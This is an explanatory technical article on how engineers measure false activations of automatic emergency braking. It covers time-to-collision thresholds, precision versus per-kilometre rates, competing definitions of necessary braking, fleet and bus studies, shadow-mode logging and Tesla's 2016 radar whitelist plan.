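# Measuring false alarms in driver-assistance systems with fleet data and shadow-mode testing

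## Automatic braking and the cost of a false alarm

Driver-assistance systems warn the driver or take over part of the steering, accelerating or braking while a human remains in charge. The most forceful of them, automatic emergency braking (AEB), applies the brakes by itself when it predicts an imminent collision. Occasionally it brakes when no collision was coming. Engineers use the terms "false positive" and "false activation" for any warning or braking command that the situation did not require. Carmakers want to know how often these events happen before they switch a system on, and regulators want to know before they make one compulsory. The events are rare, so driving a test car for a month gives little evidence of how often they happen. Instead, engineers run the software in human-driven cars without letting it warn or brake (shadow mode), replay recorded drives through it, and count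 events in cars already on the road. Regulators also use complaint files and track tests.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is now close to universal on new cars. The European Union has required it on newly registered cars since July 2024. In the United States, twenty carmakers pledged in 2016 to put it on at least 95% of their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. All of them have now done so, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. With that many cars on the road, even a very low rate of false braking will startle many drivers.

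### What the systems do

Forward collision warning (FCW), the mildest function, alerts the driver with a light, a sound or a vibration but does not brake. Sensors measure the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing, and the car gives the alert if a collision may be imminent. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes if the driver has not braked at all, and adds force if the driver has braked too weakly to avoid the crash. These descriptions come from *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 rule in which the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), required AEB on future light vehicles. The car usually warns the driver first, then brakes if the driver does nothing.

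Unlike automatic braking, adaptive cruise control runs only when the driver turns it on. It holds a set speed and slows down when necessary to keep a gap to the car in front. Combining it with lane centering, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane, makes a Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot. Level 2, on a standard scale of driving automation from 0 to 5, means that the system steers and controls speed continuously while the driver must supervise. MITRE, the non-profit that runs a data-sharing scheme for US carmakers, found that by 2023 adaptive cruise control and lane centering were each on more than half of new American cars.

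A car may have two separate systems that brake automatically. Cruise control routinely brakes many times in a trip. AEB monitors the road for the whole drive but, for most drivers on most days, should not brake.

### From sensor to brake

Real AEB software is proprietary and complicated. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, built a deliberately simple version, and its steps are easy to follow:

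1. Detect the road users ahead, here anything within a 60-degree field of view and 200 metres.
2. Track them from one moment to the next, which gives each one a speed, a heading and an acceleration. (The simple system reads these values straight from recorded traffic data. A real one has to work them out from camera or radar signals.)
3. Predict where the car and each of the others will be over the next five seconds, assuming they carry on as they are.
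4. Check whether any two predicted paths bring the vehicles into contact.
5. If they do, compute the time to collision (TTC), and compare it with a threshold. Below 1.6 seconds the system brakes partially, and below 0.6 seconds it brakes as hard as it can.

The whole cycle repeats 25 times a second, and a predicted collision has to persist for more than 0.3 seconds before it counts.

When both vehicles hold their speed, TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed. Take a car doing 72 km/h (20 metres per second) that comes up behind a van doing 36 km/h (10 metres per second), with 30 metres between them. The gap closes at 10 metres per second, so TTC is 3 seconds and the system does nothing. If neither driver reacts, then 1.4 seconds later the gap is 16 metres, TTC is 1.6 seconds, and partial braking begins. Without that braking, the gap one second later would be 6 metres and TTC would be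 0.6 seconds, the point at which full braking begins.

Now suppose that the van was about to turn into a driveway, and the driver behind could see its indicator. A second later it would have left the lane. At 16 metres the numbers are the same, so the system brakes. The van was real, and the measurements and the division were correct, but the van did not stay in the lane. Other false activations start in earlier steps, for instance when the detection step registers a shadow or a roadside sign as an obstacle in the lane. A vehicle standing half on the shoulder is also hard to tell apart from harmless things beside the road, and sometimes it really is in the way.

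### Four outcomes and one threshold

Each moment of driving falls into one of four boxes, depending on whether braking was required and whether the system braked.

| | System activates | System does not activate |
|---|---|---|
| Braking required | Correct activation (true positive) | Missed activation (false negative) |
| Braking not required | False activation (false positive) | Correct inaction (true negative) |

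Engineers disagree about what "required" should mean, but the arithmetic below works under any definition, provided that it stays fixed.

No choice of threshold can eliminate both false alarms and missed collisions, and a little algebra shows why. If the closing speed is *v* and the system brakes when TTC falls to *T*, the remaining gap is *vT*. To cancel the closing speed within that gap, the car must decelerate at *v*²/(2*vT*), which is *v*/(2*T*). Tyres on a dry road can provide about 8 metres per second squared, so AEB can prevent a collision up to a closing speed of about 35 km/h with *T* at 0.6 seconds, and about 92 km/h with *T* at 1.6 seconds. Both limits are overestimates, since they assume full braking force from the first instant. Above the limit, braking reduces the impact speed but does not prevent the collision.

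The argument against braking early is that human drivers routinely pass through low values of TTC without crashing, because they brake late or the other car moves out of the way. Betschinske and Peters ran their simple system on drone recordings of real traffic, covering some 58,600 kilometres of driving by cars. Of the 250 braking events they evaluated, 210 were partial braking at the 1.6-second threshold and only 40 were full braking at 0.6 seconds. At the intersections in their data there were 169 events in 602 kilometres, or one every 3.6 kilometres. Some of these may have been justified, but drivers don't come within a second or two of a real crash every 3.6 kilometres, so a system that braked this often would be unsellable.

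A designer can also cut false activations by filtering out whole classes of object, but the system then misses real hazards in those classes. The simple system ignores oncoming vehicles, which removes many false predictions on two-way roads but means it will never brake for a head-on collision. Better sensors and better prediction can reduce both false and missed activations, whereas moving a threshold reduces one and increases the other.

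### Precision, rate and fourteen billion decisions

Two numbers commonly describe a system's false-alarm performance, and they measure different things. Precision is the share of activations that were required. The false-activation rate is the number of false activations per kilometre or per hour driven.

A fleet that drives 10 million kilometres at an average of 50 km/h is on the road for 200,000 hours, or 720 million seconds. If the system evaluates the road 20 times a second, it makes about 14 billion decisions over that distance. Even if it wrongly decides to brake only once in a billion decisions, which would be an excellent rate for almost any other detector, the fleet still gets about 14 false activations, or 1.4 per million kilometres.

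With 14 false activations, precision depends on how many real emergencies the fleet met. If the fleet drove in dense city traffic and the system braked correctly 86 times, precision is 86%. If it drove the same distance on quiet motorways and the system braked correctly 6 times, precision drops to 30%. Most of the braking is then false, although the software is no worse and drivers meet false activations just as often per kilometre. This base-rate problem arises because required braking is so rare, compared with the billions of moments when nothing is wrong, that a tiny error rate on those ordinary moments can produce more activations than the emergencies do.

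The false-activation rate can also improve while precision stays the same. If a carmaker delays braking so that false and correct activations both fall by half, the false-activation rate halves and precision does not change. Drivers lose half of their protection, but neither measure reflects this loss. Neither counts missed activations, so even a system that never brakes would have a perfect false-activation rate.

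Decisions made a twentieth of a second apart are not independent, though the fourteen billion figure treats them as if they were. If errors occurred independently in each frame, the 0.3-second rule would eliminate nearly all of them. Even with one frame in a hundred wrong, the chance of eight wrong frames in a row would be one in ten thousand trillion. The troublesome errors persist, because a sign that registers as an obstacle in one frame will very likely register as one in the next. The one-in-a-billion figure is therefore best read as an average that shows the scale of the problem. The better measure on the road is the number of whole braking events per kilometre.

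The rate of braking events also depends on the roads driven, so it means very little without a description of them. Betschinske and Peters found no braking events in 35,961 kilometres of motorway recordings, but the same software braked every 3.6 kilometres at intersections.

### What is at stake on each side

Betschinske and Peters list the harms of false braking as discomfort, lost trust and a higher risk of being hit from behind. The collision risk is the obvious safety problem, since the system creates a danger where there was none. Lost trust may matter as much over time, because a driver who switches AEB off after two frightening false alarms loses its protection in a real emergency.

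AEB also has a large benefit. US police recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, by NHTSA's count, with 1,798 deaths and 574,000 injuries. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), from PARTS, the data-sharing partnership between carmakers and NHTSA mentioned above, gives the best current estimate of AEB's effect on these crashes. Cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 49.1% less often than cars without it (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 49.7%), and 55.3% less often in crashes with a moderate or worse injury. The systems have been improving, with the overall reduction rising from 45.5% for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for 2021–2023. These figures compare cars built with AEB and cars built without it, whether or not anyone had turned it off.

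The 49% figure does not subtract any harm from false braking. PARTS had crash records but no mileage, so it estimated each group's exposure to traffic from crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, assuming that AEB does not affect those. In round numbers, if cars without AEB strike another vehicle 100 times for every 100 times they are struck, and cars with AEB strike 51 times for every 100, the reduction is 49%. But if false braking caused 5 extra strikes from behind for every 100, the ratio for cars with AEB would become 51 to 105. The apparent reduction would *rise* to 51%, so the added harm would make AEB look more effective. PARTS cites comparisons with actual miles driven in support of its assumption, and the distortion is probably small, but the estimate is not evidence that false braking is harmless.

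The same records also contain weak evidence of missed activations. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examined 495,253 crashes in which a car struck the one ahead, and found cars with AEB over-represented on curves, on wintry surfaces and among older drivers. AEB may help least in these conditions, but the study found only an association and cannot show whether the system was working at the time.

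Regulators are still deciding how to weigh the two sides. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its AEB rule from 2029 to 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*), and asked for data on false-positive braking and the safety risks of unexpected braking. The agency noted that current systems have trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The algebra above suggests why high speed makes it harder to avoid both contact and false alarms. To stop for a stationary car from 100 km/h on a dry road, a system has to begin full braking at least 1.7 seconds before impact, and the earlier it has to brake, the more often the car ahead would have moved out of the way anyway.

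### Two kinds of phantom braking

Drivers use "phantom braking" to describe unexpected braking by either AEB or cruise control, which makes it harder to count the false alarms from each. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed an investigation into 695,000 Tesla cars in June 2026, concerned sudden slowdowns that happened only with cruise control, Autopilot or Tesla's Full Self-Driving engaged. The agency called the alleged defect "separate and distinct" from AEB. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds at motorway speed, with nothing ahead in their lane. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

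To a driver, a slowdown like that may feel much like emergency braking, but the records can be used to tell the two apart. In these cars, AEB monitors the road whether or not cruise control is on, and it sounds and displays a collision warning when it intervenes. An unexpected slowdown with cruise control on and no warning therefore points to cruise control as the cause.

False AEB activations and cruise-control slowdowns also need different denominators. AEB works for the whole drive, so its false activations should be divided by all the kilometres driven. Cruise control can slow the car only while it is on, so only those kilometres should count. If drivers use it for a tenth of their distance, 14 slowdowns in 10 million kilometres of driving amount to 14 in 1 million kilometres of cruise-control use, ten times the rate calculated from total distance.

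## Deciding whether a braking event was necessary

Calculating a false-activation rate requires choosing the right distance to divide by and counting the false activations. The count depends on when braking is considered "required", and engineers have not agreed on a definition. The same recordings of the same software give a different count under each definition.

### Three meanings of "required"

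Betschinske and Peters found three definitions of required braking in the literature. Under a driver-centred definition, braking is required if it matches what the driver wanted or expected. Under a criticality-centred definition, it is required if a measure of danger, such as time to collision (TTC), passes a set limit. Under an outcome-centred definition, it is required only if the car would otherwise have crashed.

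Suppose a car doing 50 km/h comes up behind a cyclist doing 18 km/h near the edge of the lane. When they are 13 metres apart, the time to collision is about 1.5 seconds, and the automatic emergency braking software, running in shadow mode, logs a brake command. The driver steers slightly left without braking and passes the cyclist with 40 centimetres of clearance.

| Definition | Label for this event | What would reverse the label |
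|---|---|---|
| What the driver wanted | False, if the driver had seen the cyclist and already planned to pull out | A driver who was looking at the radio and swerved late |
| How critical the situation was | Required, with a TTC limit of 1.6 seconds | A TTC limit of 1.4 seconds |
| Whether a crash would otherwise have happened | False, because the car missed the cyclist | Assuming that the driver would not have steered |

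The car's sensors may record exactly the same movements for the attentive driver and the distracted one, so better data about the cyclist cannot show what the driver wanted. The criticality label depends on a number that somebody picked, and Betschinske and Peters quote an earlier researcher's admission that "dangerous" has no generally accepted definition. The outcome label, though it sounds the most factual, depends on an assumption about what the driver would have done otherwise, and in this case that assumption determines the label.

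A TTC limit is also a poor proxy for what drivers want. In *Context information captures acceptability of alerts to pedestrians*, Källhammer and Smith (2015) had volunteers watch clips from a set of 300 pedestrian alerts, recorded with a night-vision system, and rate how acceptable each alert was. Four factors describing the pedestrian's position and motion relative to the road explained 85% of the variation in the ratings, and adding TTC did not improve the prediction. Drivers may still care about TTC, since the four factors could already carry some of that information. People may also judge braking more harshly than an alert.

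Some researchers mix the definitions. Lübbe (2015), in *Integrated Pedestrian Safety Assessment*, counted an activation as true if the situation needed it, but also wanted consumer tests to discourage systems from acting too early. The proposed limit came from volunteer studies of how close drivers let a pedestrian encounter get before they feel uncomfortable. Under such a test, a system could lose marks for braking while a normal driver would still feel comfortable, even if the car was otherwise going to hit the pedestrian.

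The outcome-centred definition is easy to apply in simulation, where an engineer can rerun the same scene without the brakes. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) defines a false positive as a brake command in a simulated run that ends without a collision even when the brakes are not applied. The software commanded braking in 799 (1.12%) of the 71,497 harmless runs in which something crossed the vehicle's path. Engineers can't rerun an event from a real road this way, and its recorded outcome already includes the effect of the driver's reaction.

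### Asking people to judge

Carmakers usually have people watch the recordings and decide whether the braking was necessary. Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, had specialists review every brake command from the first 10 million kilometres of a silent trial and others then check the labels independently, according to *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026).

Drivers seem to be the best judges of what they wanted, but asking them about every event is rarely practical. In *Bridging laboratory and field studies*, an earlier experiment with a pedestrian warning system, Källhammer and Smith tested whether observers could judge events in the driver's place. They asked 40 observers to rate clips lasting about 20 seconds or more, then compared the ratings with those of the drivers who had been there. The observers' ratings were less extreme and accounted for 62% of the variation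 in the drivers' ratings. That is good enough to identify which kinds of alert people dislike, but it leaves a lot of room for error in labelling individual events. The clips were also easy to judge, because the experimenters dropped any in which it was unclear which pedestrian to judge, and left out cyclists because drivers may see their risk differently.

Outsiders also disagree with one another. Betschinske and Peters asked three people with a background in automotive engineering to judge the braking events from their simple AEB system. Each reviewer watched a replay of the event from above and rated on a five-point scale whether they would want an intervention as the driver, whether the situation was critical, whether the car would have collided without braking, and whether the event was a true positive overall. On the overall question, all three gave the same answer for 73.0% of events.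 Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.697. By the usual convention, values from 0.67 to 0.80 are acceptable and higher values are strong.

The other three questions correspond to the three definitions, but their results are hard to interpret because the paper's table of agreement scores names the questions in a different order from the list that the reviewers answered. The scores are 0.711, 0.655 and 0.642. The highest belongs to either the driver's wishes or criticality, depending on whether the table's names or its numbering is correct. The reviewers had trouble agreeing on the collision question, although it sounds the most factual. Its score is either 0.655 or 0.642, and both fall just short of acceptable.

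The replay was part of the problem, because it showed only rectangles moving on a plan of the road, not what the driver could see. Video from the driver's seat would probably help, but it would not solve a worse problem: reviewers can all agree and still be wrong. For example, a car may brake for a "ghost object", which the sensors report but which does not exist, just as a real pedestrian steps towards the kerb. A reviewer who does not know which object triggered the braking sees the pedestrian and the car slowing down, and judges the braking necessary, so the engineers miss the kind of fault they are looking for.

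Reviewers' attention lapses too. In 38 of the events, the recorded outlines of two road users overlapped, which had to be an error because the task was to find crashes that had not happened. Betschinske and Peters had told the three reviewers to flag such errors. Each reviewer flagged between 50% and 97% of the overlaps, and all three missed the same one.

A small team can review a few hundred brake commands by hand. But the software also predicts many collisions that never become urgent enough for braking. These could show where its predictions go wrong, but there are too many to review manually. On the motorway recordings, the simple system made numerous such predictions without ever commanding the brakes.

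### Comparing the prediction with what happened next

AEB brakes because it has predicted a collision, so a computer can check the prediction afterwards. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a New Approach for Reducing the Safety Validation Effort of Driving*, proposed this as a way to reduce test driving. They split the chance of a hazardous intervention into how often the software makes a false prediction and how likely a false prediction is to cause the intervention. False predictions are more common than false braking, so they should take less driving to measure.

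Betschinske and Peters turned the idea into a rule for labelling brake commands. They tried it on their simple system, with its TTC thresholds of 1.6 and 0.6 seconds. The rule works as follows:

1. Save the prediction. At the moment of the brake command, keep the positions that the software expected for the car and the other road user over the next five seconds.
2. Take the other road user's actual movements from the recording, on the assumption that they would have been the same whatever the car did.
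3. Replace the car's actual motion with a hypothetical one. The hypothetical car follows the path that the real car took, but keeps the acceleration it had when the software made the prediction. This removes any later braking by the driver, and imitates a driver who has not noticed the danger.
4. Look for contact. The prediction counts as true only if the outlines of the hypothetical car and the other road user overlap within the five seconds. Any gap, however small, makes it false.
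5. Check the recording itself. If the outlines overlap there too, either the position data are wrong or there was a real crash. Without a separate record of a crash, the event counts as false.

In the earlier example, a car doing 20 metres per second is 16 metres behind a van doing 10. The system commands braking, and the driver brakes hard at the same moment. Judged by the recording alone, the activation looks false because there was no crash. Without the driver's braking, the hypothetical car reaches the van 1.6 seconds later, so the activation counts as true. If the van had left the lane after one second, the hypothetical car would not have hit it, and the activation would count as false.

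A master's thesis from the same university project illustrates how misleading the driver's reaction can be. *Analysis of the Potential of Divergence Metrics for Trajectory Predictions* (2024) used machine learning to look for unusually large differences between predicted paths and the paths later taken, to test whether these indicated false activations. The link was too weak to confirm this. A preliminary follow-up suggested that unusual movements of the car itself were associated with *correct* activations, which makes sense because drivers in real danger do not carry on as predicted.

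Step 3 removes the driver's braking but keeps the steering. In the cyclist example, the hypothetical car copies the swerve and misses by 40 centimetres, so the event gets the label "false", even if the driver was looking at the radio and swerved at the last instant. The drone recordings also lack the dimensions of cyclists, so Betschinske and Peters assumed a width of at least 60 centimetres. That assumption could decide the label when the car passes with only a few centimetres to spare.

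### What the rule found

The simple system produced 358 brake commands. Betschinske and Peters dropped 108 of them because one of the two road users left the recording before the predicted collision, mostly by passing out of the drone's view. They dropped 46 of the remaining 250 for possible data errors: the 38 with overlapping outlines, three in which a reviewer had mistaken a close pass for an overlap, and five with implausible motion. That left 204 events, of which the rule marked 36 as true and 168 as false.

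Before the reviewers saw these labels, their overall ratings differed from the rule's by an average of 0.31 points on the five-point scale, and from each other's by about 0.40 points. The rule therefore agreed with the reviewers slightly more closely than another reviewer would have, though one of the three disagreed with it more than with either colleague. That reviewer often gave neutral or moderate ratings, which increased the measured disagreement because the rule gives only the two extreme ratings.

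The average makes the rule look better than it is, because most of the 204 events were plainly false and any sensible method would have classified them correctly. All three reviewers at least somewhat agreed with the rule on about 92% of the false events, but on only 15 of the 36 true ones. They had also seen the rule's labels before giving their judgments, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

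Of the 204 activations, 168 were false, which gives a precision of 18%. The 82% that were false is a share of activations, not a rate per kilometre, and it does not show how often AEB is wrong in general. Betschinske and Peters kept their software deliberately simple, and all but 14 of the 250 events came from roundabouts, intersections and a university campus, where people constantly turn and give way instead of carrying on as predicted. A carmaker would filter out most of these predictions before they reached the brakes. The software also worked from drone data, which avoided most of the sensor faults that cause false braking in real cars.

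*BLInD* (2026), which compares ways of predicting a driver's path, uses about 98,000 harmless moments chosen to provoke false braking, and describes the set as "not a production-level FP estimate". Such hard cases are useful for comparing two versions of the software, but they do not show how often an ordinary driver will get a false alarm.

### A bus fleet and two fixed criteria

Gong and Wang (2026) labelled automatic emergency braking (AEB) events from 20 city buses in regular service in London for *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology carried out with Volvo Buses. They processed 3,160 recordings made between December 2023 and May 2026 and found 123 events in which the AEB status signal showed partial or full braking, the deceleration reached at least 1.5 m/s², and the bus was travelling faster than 10 km/h.

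An event then counted as false if it met either of two conditions, which come from specifications by Transport for London, the city's transport authority:

- **Condition A:** the system acted too early. TTC was above 1.4 seconds or, for a bus doing more than about 30 km/h, above its speed in metres per second divided by six.
- **Condition B:** the driver did not brake within 1.2 seconds of the activation.

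Condition A tests criticality, while Condition B uses whether the driver braked as a sign of what the driver thought. If a bus had passed the cyclist in the earlier example, the TTC limit at 50 km/h would have been 2.3 seconds, so braking at a TTC of 1.5 seconds would not have been too early. But the event would still have counted as false because the driver never braked.

By these criteria, 63 of the 123 activations (51.2%) were false and 60 were true. Condition A alone, Condition B alone, and both together each accounted for 21 of the false activations.

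The near-even split depends heavily on how Gong and Wang handled missing data. They had a usable TTC for only 57 of the events. When TTC was missing, they counted Condition A as not met, so the label depended only on whether the driver had braked. In 60 events the radar had no target ahead, yet 43 of those were still labeled true. City bus drivers brake often, for stops, lights and queues. If the system reacts to a ghost object while the driver is slowing down for a bus stop, the event gets a "true" label. Human reviewers make the same mistake with ghost objects in tense scenes.

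Gong and Wang included a consistency check that should have caught this. Under this check, a true label is a sign of an upstream error unless the event had a target close ahead and a TTC within the limit. Of the 60 true labels, 49 fail. Relabelling the 43 no-target events labelled true as false would raise the false share to 86%, but that would go too far because some may have involved a real vehicle or pedestrian that the analysis failed to match. Leaving out all 60 no-target events would put the false share at 73%. Either figure is about as defensible as 51%.

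Another difficulty with Condition B is that it is much weaker evidence when the system is live than when it is silent. A driver who feels the bus braking by itself may reasonably leave the braking to the system, and Gong and Wang acknowledge that such an activation would wrongly count as false. But they also describe the data as coming from a shadow-mode or non-intervention setting. If neither the system nor the driver braked and no crash followed, braking was almost certainly unnecessary, unless the driver steered to avoid a collision. That exception is substantial, because drivers turned the wheel by more than three degrees in 65 of the 123 events.

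The thesis also reports that drivers were already braking in 56 of the 60 true events but only 18 of the 63 false ones, and treats this as a sign that driver behaviour distinguishes the two. Much of the difference follows from how false events are defined, because Condition B counts an event as false whenever the driver does not brake.

Only one event had video, and it supported the event's "true" label. Nobody has checked any of the false labels against video. A single bus produced 27 of the 63 false activations, possibly because of its route, its software or a badly aligned sensor. Gong and Wang call the labels candidates for expert review.

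### Which way to lean when in doubt

Betschinske and Peters wanted their rule never to label a false activation as justified, even if it sometimes labels a justified one as false. The argument for this is strong when the aim is to find faults. If an engineer wrongly accepts a dangerous false activation, nobody looks at it again and the fault may go on sale with the car, whereas wrongly rejecting a good activation only wastes an hour of review.

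The rule does not fully satisfy its own principle, however. In 21 of the 36 events that it marked as true, at least one reviewer was neutral or disagreed. In 18 of these, the real car was still accelerating or had only begun to brake lightly, and the hypothetical car continued doing so until it hit something. A change in acceleration of well under 1 metre per second squared, which almost any driver would have managed, would have avoided the collision. In the other three, the hypothetical collision came more than a second later than it should have. The rule was supposed to exclude doubtful labels of this kind. Betschinske and Peters suggest also measuring how urgent the hypothetical collision was, which would bring a criticality limit back into an outcome-centred method.

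Among the 168 events marked as false, 15 received a neutral or dissenting rating, and all of them were close passes like the one with the cyclist. Switching those 15 to true would lower the false share from 82% to 75%, while switching the 21 doubtful true labels to false would raise it to 93%. Precision on the same recordings, with the same software, would therefore be 25% or 7% depending on which labels were switched.

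Missing data inflate the count of false alarms further, because the rule labels an event false if its track ends early or if outlines overlap in the recording. Betschinske and Peters excluded 108 cut-off events and 38 overlaps. Had they kept them, the false share would have been about 90%, partly because the drone's view did not extend far enough down the road. In Gong and Wang's study, missing data had the opposite effect, since a missing TTC made a "true" label more likely. The difference between the 82% from the drone recordings and the 51% from the buses therefore reflects how the studies treated missing data more than it reflects differences between cars and buses.

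Overstating false activations may also reduce safety by leading designers to delay braking. Driving more kilometres does not correct the error either, because the labels remain biased.

Betschinske and Peters recommend using their rule alongside human reviewers for now, as a first label or a consistency check. Engineers could then report two counts of false alarms, one that treats every doubtful event as false and one that treats them all as justified. If the system is acceptable even on the higher count, engineers can make a decision without settling the doubtful events. If it is acceptable only on the lower count, the doubtful events are the first to review, using video and a record of which object triggered the brakes.

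## How shadow mode compares the system with the human driver

In shadow mode, nobody in the car notices when the system decides to brake, so the car has to save the video and the record of the triggering object that a reviewer will need. The driver's behaviour is also evidence. If the system called for braking and the driver carried on unharmed, braking may have been unnecessary.

### From the sensors to the upload

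The candidate software, the version engineers are considering for release, runs on a computer in the car and receives live camera and radar signals. The car logs the software's commands instead of sending them to the brakes. *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) describes this as a rule that the tested system has no access to the actuators, the parts that brake, steer and accelerate. The software also must not trigger warning lights or sounds, because a driver who notices a warning may brake in response, and that reaction would no longer be independent of the system.

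Running the software in the car tests both its logic and how it performs on the vehicle's hardware. An engineer interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of nine companies, said that models may behave differently after they are converted and integrated into a vehicle's limited hardware, where delays matter. At 100 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres during each tenth of a second of delay. Shadow mode can reveal such delays in the software but not in the brakes, because they never receive the command.

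Many customer cars already have a working AEB system, so an old version may be controlling the brakes while the candidate runs silently. If the old version brakes, the log has to record that, or a reviewer will mistake its braking for the driver's.

Cars record far more data than they can send, so the recorder uses a ring buffer, a block of memory in which new data continually overwrite the oldest. A trigger, such as a brake command from the candidate, makes the car keep what is in the buffer and record for a few more seconds. At 100 km/h, a recording that runs from ten seconds before the command to five seconds after it covers about 420 metres of road. This trigger finds correct and false activations, but finding missed ones requires a second trigger, such as hard braking by the driver while the candidate does nothing.

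An engineer at a large Chinese carmaker told Song, Gao and colleagues that complete logs are difficult to get from vehicles, especially when someone has to transfer the data by hand or the vehicle is in another region. Restrictions on moving data across borders may also force a company to set up local data centres and remove sensitive details. If busy city drives produce the largest files and those files fail to upload most often, the false-activation count will be too low.

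A reviewer who was not in the car needs at least the following:

| What the car logs | What the reviewer uses it for |
|---|---|
| Video and radar data from before and after the command | Checking whether the object existed and where it was |
| The object that triggered the command, with its predicted path | Telling a correct detection from a lucky one |
| The time, strength and duration of the command | Telling a brief touch of the brakes from an emergency stop |
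| Pedals, steering, indicators and, if permitted, the driver's gaze | Reconstructing what the driver did and whether the driver was looking |
| Speed, acceleration and location | Recalculating time to collision (TTC) and finding other drives past the same spot |
| Software version, sensor type and any action by a live system | Knowing which system the result applies to |
| Total distance and hours, including drives without a command | Turning a count into a rate |

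All of these need a common clock. If the pedal data lag the radar data by half a second, a driver who braked before the system will appear to have braked after it. The last row is easy to neglect because no trigger fires on an uneventful drive, but 500 kilometres without a clip still count in the denominator.

### An overhead sign at 100 km/h

Suppose a car is climbing towards a crest at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, and a large metal sign hangs over the road at the top. From the slope, the sign appears straight ahead, and the radar can't measure its height well enough to show that the car will pass underneath. The silent system uses the thresholds of the simple AEB system described earlier, so it would start partial braking at a TTC of 1.6 seconds.

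| Time before the sign | Distance | Silent system | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 s | 139 m | Registers a stationary object in the lane and predicts a collision | Holds 100 km/h |
| 3.0 s | 83 m | Still predicts a collision, but TTC is above the threshold | Holds 100 km/h |
| 1.6 s | 44 m | Commands partial braking, which triggers the recorder | Keeps a foot on the accelerator |
| 0.8 s | 22 m | Withdraws the command as the road levels off and the sign moves out of the predicted path | Holds 100 km/h |
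| 0 s | 0 m | Commands nothing | Passes under the sign |

The recorder keeps running for five seconds after the command, then saves the clip. If the system had controlled the brakes, braking at 4 metres per second squared for 0.8 seconds would have slowed the car by about 12 km/h. Shadow mode cannot show how a driver following close behind would have reacted.

The comparison with the driver is close to conclusive here because the software predicted a collision at a particular place, and 1.6 seconds later the car drove through that place at full speed. This holds whether or not the driver was paying attention. The reviewer only has to confirm that the car stayed in its lane and that the reflection came from the sign.

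### When the driver brakes, swerves or looks away

If there were a queue of traffic beyond the crest, the driver might see brake lights and start to slow down 0.2 seconds after the silent command. A rule that checks only whether the driver braked soon afterwards, like the one in the London bus study, would mark the activation as correct. Only the record of the triggering object would show that the system issued the command because of the sign.

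It also helps to compare how hard the driver braked with how hard the system would have braked. Suppose the driver slows at 2 metres per second squared while the silent system requests 8. A live system would have added 6 metres per second squared of braking that the driver did not ask for. A yes-or-no comparison misses this large disagreement because it records braking in both cases.

Swerving is harder to interpret. Suppose the sign is replaced by a broken-down car that the driver can avoid by moving 2 metres sideways. If the driver steers one way for half of the available time *t* and back for the other half, moving a distance *y* takes a sideways acceleration of 4*y*/*t*². A driver who starts steering two seconds before reaching the car needs 2 metres per second squared, a brisk but manageable lane change. A driver who starts one second before needs 8, about the most that tyres can provide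 on a dry road. The system issues its silent brake command 1.6 seconds before the car, after the first driver has begun to steer and before the second has. Neither driver brakes, so a rule based on the brake pedal gives them the same label even though the second nearly crashed, whereas a rule that used the timing and sharpness of the steering could distinguish them.

The driving data may not show that a driver was inattentive. If a pedestrian steps into the road and back again, a driver who was watching and one who was reading a text message may both hold their speed, and only a camera facing the driver could show the difference. A disagreement between the system and the driver is therefore a reason to review the event, but it does not prove that the system was wrong.

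Some researchers compare whole paths instead of brake commands. In *Automated Driving in Silent-Mode (AUSM)*, a project at THI, a technical university in Ingolstadt, Germany, a planner continually calculates a path while a person drives. Researchers can then compare this path with the one the driver took. This reveals disagreements long before an emergency, but it also produces many harmless ones, since two good drivers rarely take exactly the same line through a bend.

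### Tesla's radar plan of 2016

In September 2016, Tesla announced a plan to let its cars brake based on radar even when the camera had not detected an obstacle (*Upgrading Autopilot*, 2016). Until then, the cars had used radar only to supplement the camera. The hardest part of the plan was dealing with overhead signs.

Radar works through fog, rain and snow, but metal reflects it like a mirror. A dish-shaped piece of metal also amplifies the reflection, so the concave bottom of a discarded soda can may look like a large obstacle. To address this, Tesla processed six times as many radar objects as before, with more information about each. It also combined snapshots taken every tenth of a second into a three-dimensional picture, which helps separate real objects from false reflections.

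Neither remedy solves the sign problem. In the example above, the radar takes 34 snapshots between 5 and 1.6 seconds before the car reaches the sign, and all correctly show a solid, stationary object. Tesla noted that navigation data and GPS heights were not accurate enough to show whether the car would pass underneath. By the time the slope of the road changed, it would be too late to brake for a real obstacle.

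So Tesla planned to learn from its customers' driving, in stages:

1. The cars record the positions of signs, bridges and other stationary objects, and take no action.
2. Each car silently compares the moments when it would have braked with what the driver did, and uploads the result.
3. When several cars have driven safely past an object, Tesla adds it to a whitelist of known locations. Drives count whether Autopilot was on or off.
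4. When the data show that false braking would be rare, the cars start to brake mildly on radar alone. The force increases with the system's confidence, and reaches full strength when a collision is about 99.99% certain.

The software started to reach cars on 21 September 2016 and made them more reliant on radar, according to the news report *Tesla updates software to improve radar* (2016). But Fortune (2016) reported that the cars would at first behave as before while they gathered data for the whitelist.

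The plan suits fixed objects such as signs well, because later drivers can confirm what earlier drivers found. Nobody can repeat an encounter with a pedestrian. Starting with mild braking also limits the harm if the whitelist is incomplete.

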